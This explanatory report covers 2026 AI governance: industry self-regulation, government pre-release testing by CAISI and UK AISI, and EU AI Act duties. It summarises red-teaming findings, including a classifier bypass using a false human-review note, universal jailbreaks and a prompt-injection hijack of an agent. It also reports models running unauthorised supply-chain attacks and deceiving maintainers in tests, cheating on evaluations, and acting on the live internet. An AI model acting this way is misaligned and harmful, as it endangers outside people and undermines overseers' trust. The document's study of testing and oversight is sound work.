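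OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Cooperation can help because someone who spreads requests across several services may look like an ordinary customer to each company, and the pattern may appear only when the companies compare their records.

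Meserole presented distillation to Congress as a security problem. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the weights, no company can cut off a malicious user. Meserole also warned that rival states could use distillation to speed up their AI development and then use the resulting models against the United States.

The companies also have a clear commercial motive. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimated unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. Toner explained that the companies classed the copying as a breach of contract because its purpose was to train competing models. That objection would apply even if the copier had excellent safeguards.

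The cooperation therefore serves both safety and revenue, and the agreement's limits do little to separate the two. Distillation through fraudulent accounts can count as unauthorised access, which is in the category of threats, and blocking those accounts serves both purposes. The safety argument is strongest when the copier releases an open-weight model with weak safeguards, and weakest when the main harm is that a customer can buy a similar service for less. Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular, which suggests that companies are unsure how far they can cooperate against a competitor.

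This work also makes the Forum less likely to become an international body. MiniMax signed the same Seoul commitments as the American companies, but Anthropic treats it as an attacker in this dispute. The agreement gives Forum members no channel for warning DeepSeek about a flaw in its models, which people download worldwide.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Forum recommends practices but does not check whether its members follow them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete for scarce experts. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that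 it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American press reports.

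The companies went ahead without the government. They tentatively named their group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The group was still only a plan in early December.

According to 李, the authority is intended to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Specifying how companies should carry out their promises could fill a large gap in the Seoul commitments, which let each company interpret its own.

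In September, the planners still disagreed about whether the authority should run its own tests. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the authority to add to its work. The planners had not settled how the two bodies would divide that work or set out any enforcement powers. They were considering well-known candidates to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advised CAISI and sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He would bring unusual expertise, but the authority would need firm rules on conflicts of interest if people with such ties were to judge OpenAI.

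The choice of companies to assess is another difficulty. The planners did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would write the test for which models the standards cover. Cohere's chief executive accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere is a smaller competitor with a low-scoring safety framework, so it has its own interest in the argument. But the objection holds regardless of who makes it, because three companies that write the rules for a market can make compliance expensive for newcomers, even unintentionally.

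### Self-regulation in finance, nuclear power and chemicals

FINRA is a private body, but it gets most of its power from the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. FINRA examines its members, fines them and can bar a broker from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments, so competitors do not have the final say over who can trade. The plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in September copies FINRA's private form and industry funding, but not its compulsory membership or public supervisor.

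The American nuclear industry created an effective self-regulator without a law requiring companies to join. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. A team spends about two weeks on site, watches people work, and compares what it sees with the industry's standards. INPO then grades the plant and shares the result with the chief executives of the other utilities. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

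In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the utilities accepted this treatment because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and senior executives left. The government's power to close a plant had given INPO's opinion much more weight.

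Rees's evidence is a detailed history with no comparison group, because every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO. The government was also tightening its own supervision in the same years, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate. The Peach Bottom case is persuasive mainly because the same managers ignored INPO before the shutdown and could not ignore it afterwards.

The chemical industry offers a better statistical test. Its American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years they reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

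In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. They used emissions data that companies had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996, covering more than 3,000 plants owned by members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much pollution a plant of a given size and industry would normally produce, which let them track whether each company was getting cleaner or dirtier relative to its peers.

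Companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted each firm's membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The exact figure depends on whether those factors affected pollution only through membership, but the results of both studies are in the same direction. A likely explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company did what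 membership required.

The table compares these schemes with the two AI bodies. The Responsible Care column describes the programme in the 1990s, before the association required outside certification.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care | Frontier Model Forum | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nearly all brokers, by law | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the trade association | Six US developers | Undecided |
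| Who checks members | FINRA's examiners | Teams that include staff from other plants | Mostly the members themselves | Nobody, as far as is public | Certified auditors, perhaps its own testers |
| Cost of failing | Fines or exclusion | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs | Little | None known | Undecided |
| Regulator behind it | Securities and Exchange Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None enforced its codes | None | None planned |

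FINRA and INPO can find out what a member is doing and impose consequences for failure, and a government agency can step in if that doesn't work. Responsible Care had none of these advantages in its early years, and the Forum has none now. The Forum's information exchange may still be useful, because warning a competitor about a shared flaw requires little enforcement. A promise to delay a profitable model is much harder to keep. If the Forum in its present form took responsibility for such promises, Responsible Care would be the closest precedent.

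The planned authority could become more like INPO if it sends capable auditors into companies and shares their findings with the other members. To some extent, one AI developer's failure affects the others, as it did among nuclear utilities. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, public concern extended to the whole industry. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers, which gives them more reason to hide problems and suspect one another's motives.

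The authority may yet get government backing. The White House has told the developers in its voluntary Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which could create demand for the authority's certificates. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that three proposals in Congress would go much further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. A developer that ignored the authority's auditors could then face scrutiny from officials with the power to stop a release.

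An American regulator would still not cover Chinese and European developers. Nuclear operators partly solved the same problem after the Chernobyl disaster by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It had members from both sides of the Cold War, and its teams began to review plants across borders, though the association depends on national regulators to force repairs. Frontier developers have no equivalent, and the dispute over distillation makes it hard to imagine engineers from Anthropic and DeepSeek inspecting each other's work.

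## Government agreements to test models before release

Several developers let government testers examine their unreleased models under voluntary access agreements. The best documented agreements are with CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. They let officials test a company's claims rather than only read them, but they do not give either institute the power to demand a model or block a release.

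### The two institutes and their agreements

The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order and was first called the AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the institute was expected at the time to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. It kept testing models, but with more emphasis on national security and competition with China.

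In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That total is hard to interpret because the announcement does not list the models or say how many evaluations took place before release.

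Britain's institute also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it aims to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. The table shows the main relationships that each institute or its government has made public.

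| Developer | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement in August 2024, since renegotiated | Published its first test before release in November 2024 |
| OpenAI | Agreement in August 2024, since renegotiated | Published its first test before release in December 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement in May 2026 | Expanded its partnership in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agreement in May 2026 | Announced a partnership in May 2026 |
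| xAI | Agreement in May 2026 | No partnership announced on its blog |
| Meta | White House still urging it to sign in June 2026 | No partnership announced on its blog |

### What the testers receive

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they give the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a long series of tests in which UK AISI tried to get help with biological weapons from ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and from GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers:

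- versions of its models with some safeguards removed;
- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- its internal rules on which biological questions a model should refuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse;
- special settings that turned off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The versions without safeguards are especially important because when a normal model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. A version that tries to answer everything shows what an attacker could learn by getting past the safeguards. The testers then attack the protected version to find out how difficult its safeguards are to get past.

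Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar procedure. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. Testers could also see live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, which are AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. They could use these scores to tell whether a failed attack had come close.

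Such deep access creates risks, since a leak could give criminals an unprotected model or a guide to its defences. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified facilities, where officials can also compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer may not see. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

### Time, subjects and results

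No common rule sets how long testers get. Access for outside testers in general has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. UK AISI began biological tests for OpenAI in May 2025 and continued them through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

Shorter tests can be much less informative. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time and partly because Astra often identified its scenarios as possible tests. Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is if they allow too little computing power. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found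 that raising the usual limits on how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured capabilities.

CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and other threats to national security. UK AISI tests for these dangers and also studies whether models deceive people, sabotage research or act outside their instructions.

The developer receives the findings and decides how to respond. The public descriptions of the agreements include no obligation to act on an adverse finding, and NIST calls the resulting changes voluntary product improvements. Officials in the institute's own government can also learn of the findings. UK AISI publishes some of its evaluations, and developers often summarise outside tests in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

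### Flaws that developers fixed

Developers have acted on several findings. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. Its staff then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

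CAISI had received early access to the product, but it tested the released version, so the discovery protected existing users and did not affect the launch. UK AISI's biological tests influenced OpenAI's products earlier in the process. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some software flaws, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. UK AISI then attacked the new version.

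By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests, took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. UK AISI could continue only because OpenAI had turned off account bans. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Government testers found that they could get text past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so the classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguard to address the whole class of attacks, which is the clearest public case of a government finding that led to more than a patch.

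Most of this evidence comes from companies that chose which successes to describe. But their accounts are specific, and both institutes endorsed them. NIST credited CAISI's work with UK AISI for concrete security improvements. Neither company described a finding that made it delay or cancel a release, and the repairs did not make the models safe from every attack. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reported UK AISI's conclusion that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had examined.

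### GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's tests

UK AISI published several evaluations of American models in 2026. In the spring it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Its tests of Astra later in the year examined whether a model with strong hacking skills would attack people without permission.

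OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the main test. UK AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra could try to solve the exercise legitimately or use the internet to attack outsiders' software. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could not reach any real system.

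When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other programs depend on. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

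UK AISI examined a subset of runs in which unauthorised behaviour was more likely. Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised that the messages were automated.

The rates may not carry over to real use, because Astra frequently suspected that its surroundings were simulated. The result would be less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake. UK AISI had good reason not to rely on that explanation, because in earlier security incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the results.

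UK AISI saw no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in a simulated AI company. It also found that the length of tasks Astra could complete without written reasoning might have grown about tenfold. That would make the model harder to supervise, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. It reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of the same evaluation does not include that comparison, and the system card's overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI based its claim on a different and wider set of tests. Still, the comparison would have helped anyone deciding on release day whether to trust Astra with internet access.

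It is not clear that UK AISI's results affected the release. OpenAI attributed the delays in Astra's development to its own assessment and the Hugging Face break-in.

### The argument for keeping access voluntary

A law could more easily require a developer to hand over a model than require its engineers to meet testers every week, explain how the safeguards work and build new test versions as results come in. OpenAI did all of this for UK AISI in 2025, and said the testers found failures that would have been much harder to find without such access. Anthropic likewise reported that long collaborations uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations.

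A company may give less help to testers who can also punish it, because its lawyers have reason to share only what the law requires. Under a voluntary agreement, the company gets free advice from security and weapons specialists and can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it.

The 2025 cases are good evidence that deep access works, but weaker evidence that only voluntary agreements can provide it, because nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory schemes on the same models. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the government's power to order a shutdown made the private inspectors more effective. A government might similarly require access to a model and leave the detailed work to voluntary cooperation, but it would have to decide which findings testers could share with officials who impose penalties.

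### When a developer or its government says no

The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can refuse it. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), the White House was pressing Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did, but Meta had still not signed an agreement.

A developer's home government can also obstruct testing by other governments. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before release. It wanted an American review first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave the more specific reason that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That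 concern made some sense for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, but the request left British testers waiting while Britain faced the same danger.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. The institute had lost and regained its access in less than three weeks because of decisions by officials in Washington.

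CAISI is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost his job as director in 2026 after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. If its leadership can change this quickly, CAISI may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or a company the administration favours.

### Secret terms and narrow tests

Outsiders know about the agreements mainly from press releases and company posts. These describe examples of cooperation but omit the full terms, such as how much notice a developer must give, whether it can veto publication, or what happens if it ignores a serious finding.

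The US government has been secretive about its wider testing plans too. In August 2026 it finished designing the voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities that President Trump had ordered in June. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure those abilities or report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the basic rules on who takes part and who receives the results.

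Most tests also cover only the model and not the company's conduct, including its security and internal deployment. UK AISI has begun to examine some of that conduct. In July 2026 it reported on its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems, and in October it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for developers. It still depends on each company to grant it access.

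Results from different institutes can also be hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that UK AISI and CAISI lack common methods, according to the business magazine Raconteur. The companies have an interest in preparing for only one set of tests. Using different methods has some value, since a developer cannot easily prepare a model for all of them, but a government that reads two conflicting reports needs to know whether the model or the method caused the difference.

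Cheating by models complicates the results further. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that steals the answer to an exercise can score well without the skill the exercise is meant to measure.

Testing can endanger outsiders. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in UK AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, counts them across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain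 attack. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knew of no real harm. It has since tightened the security of its tests, and the scenario it built for Astra drew on recent attacks of the same kind.

### Which governments see the models

Britain has had unusually good access to models before release for a country that is not home to OpenAI or Anthropic. In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and access. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the models were released.

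Other countries mostly have agreements with the institutes that test models rather than with the developers. UK AISI has announced partnerships with Canada's institute and the French research institute Inria, and in 2026 it agreed to share research findings and good testing practice with its Australian counterpart. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety that June. UK AISI's summaries of these arrangements do not mention access to unreleased American models. An international network of institutes also compares testing methods, but these are of limited use to a government without access to a model.

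Unequal early access matters because a government that has it can warn its hospitals and banks about a model's hacking abilities and help them fix their systems. Officials in Kenya or Brazil may have to wait for a public report, which will probably leave out details useful to both attackers and defenders.

Governments can download open-weight models and test them without an access agreement, but only after release. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found in July 2026 that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities. In a separate study that month, UK AISI estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Any country with enough specialists and computing power could run similar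 evaluations.

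## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

UK AISI lost its early access to American models for a few weeks in autumn 2026 because that access depended on the companies' consent. The European Commission can instead rely on the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has allowed its AI Office to question any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU and to test the model. The Commission can also order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market.

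### How the law reaches a company in California

EU law has long regulated products such as toys and lifts based on where companies sell them, even if they are made elsewhere. The AI Act applies the same principle to general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model, once it places the model on the EU market. A provider does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes offering the model as a download, through a chatbot or through an API (a connection through which other software uses the model).

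If OpenAI finishes a model in San Francisco and offers it to customers in Lyon, EU law requires it to test the model and protect it from theft, even if every server is in Texas. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that the rules apply regardless of where a company is headquartered and cover both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer can avoid the duties for a particular model by never offering it in the EU. If the developer clearly rules out European use but a software company still builds the model into a product for European customers, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider.

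A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt unless the models carry systemic risk.

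A representative gives officials a European address to write to but little power over the company. Articles 91 to 93, which contain the Commission's main powers over model providers, do not let officials search a developer's offices. The Commission's leverage comes from developers' sales in the EU, which has about 450 million people and many of the world's largest companies.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

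Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category that depends mainly on how much computing power went into training:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
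- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most company frameworks cover a narrower range. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 but still has to consider harmful manipulation for the EU.

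These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. That delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while legislators were still negotiating.

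### How the code turns the duties into steps

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or what it must send to the European Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and it sets out roughly the following procedure.

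1. The company writes a safety framework. It defines measurable tiers of risk, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and the points during development when it will run extra tests. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of adopting the framework.
2. For each model, it examines four risks that the code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and looks for others.
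3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
4. Independent outside evaluators also test the model, unless an exception applies.
5. The company puts safeguards in place and protects the model's weights from outside hackers and its own staff.
6. It compares the remaining risk with its tiers, leaves a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.
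7. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what could change that judgement, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. A company can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time.
8. After release, it monitors the model, reports serious incidents and keeps the Model Report up to date, at least every six months for its most capable models.

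Much of this resembles what the companies promised at Seoul, and each company still defines its own tiers. But a Seoul signatory can decide how much of its reasoning to publish, while a company that signs the code has to show officials the unredacted documents. Mistral, for example, has never published a safety framework, but by signing the code it agreed to write one and send it to the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk.

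The code calls for a description of the safeguards needed at every tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not include a full description when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI covers its European duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so the AI Office can examine whether that document includes one.

A company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone build biological weapons, and some of them depend on developers for money or access.

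The code covers the company as well as the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | The managers whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Risk support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not also run the business being monitored |
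| Risk assurance | Internal or external auditors |

The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. It must also encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for instance by letting employees raise concerns without fear of punishment. These rules address a weakness in several voluntary frameworks, where the executives who want to release a model also decide whether it is safe.

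Most of the results stay with the EU's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Governments outside the EU have no right to see the full versions.

### Who signed and what signing changes

The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can therefore point to the code's measures when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty.

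A company that does not sign the code needs to demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. For example, it might compare its own procedures with the code's and justify each difference. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models. When the first signatures came in, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

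Signing the code of practice does not protect a company that breaks the Act, and it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. Only a formal European standard can create that presumption.

The Commission's list in September 2026 contained 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The table shows the larger developers.

| Position on the code | Developers | How they show compliance on safety |
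|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | By following the code |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | By following the safety chapter |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | By other means, for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU |

Most of the other signatories are smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow that chapter.

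xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter because it supported AI safety, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It objected to the rest of the code as harmful to innovation and to the copyright provisions as overreach. It must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and transparency, but has to find its own way of showing that it does. Its signature on the safety chapter may not mean much in practice, given that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence a year later of a meaningful safety team at the company.

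Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, so it had accepted at least some of the code's practices when they were voluntary and it could interpret them itself.

No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory to the code of practice, although Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the Seoul commitments. The Act still applies to Chinese developers if they place a model on the European market. This gives the EU legal authority over companies that neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the access agreements with CAISI and UK AISI cover, though the Act is harder to enforce against a company with no European office and little European revenue.

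### The AI Office's powers, from questions to withdrawal

The Commission normally begins with a request for information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If a provider does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to open a model to testing.

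The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent specialists, advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, although the AI Office may refuse. A simple majority can send a formal alert about a model that may be dangerous.

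If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either by running the tests itself or by appointing independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers how providers must grant this access, how the Commission selects experts, and how it protects confidential information.

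A developer that refuses to cooperate with the AI Office risks a fine, even if its home government objects, while refusing UK AISI risks only bad publicity and a poorer relationship with the British government. But a company facing a possible fine may give testers less help than OpenAI gave UK AISI voluntarily in 2025.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, or to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about harm across the EU. The Commission will usually first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer its own solution, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For instance, if tests showed that a model could break into hospital networks, the provider might offer to limit access to the model's hacking abilities to approved security firms. The Commission could then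 enforce that commitment without having to design the safeguard itself.

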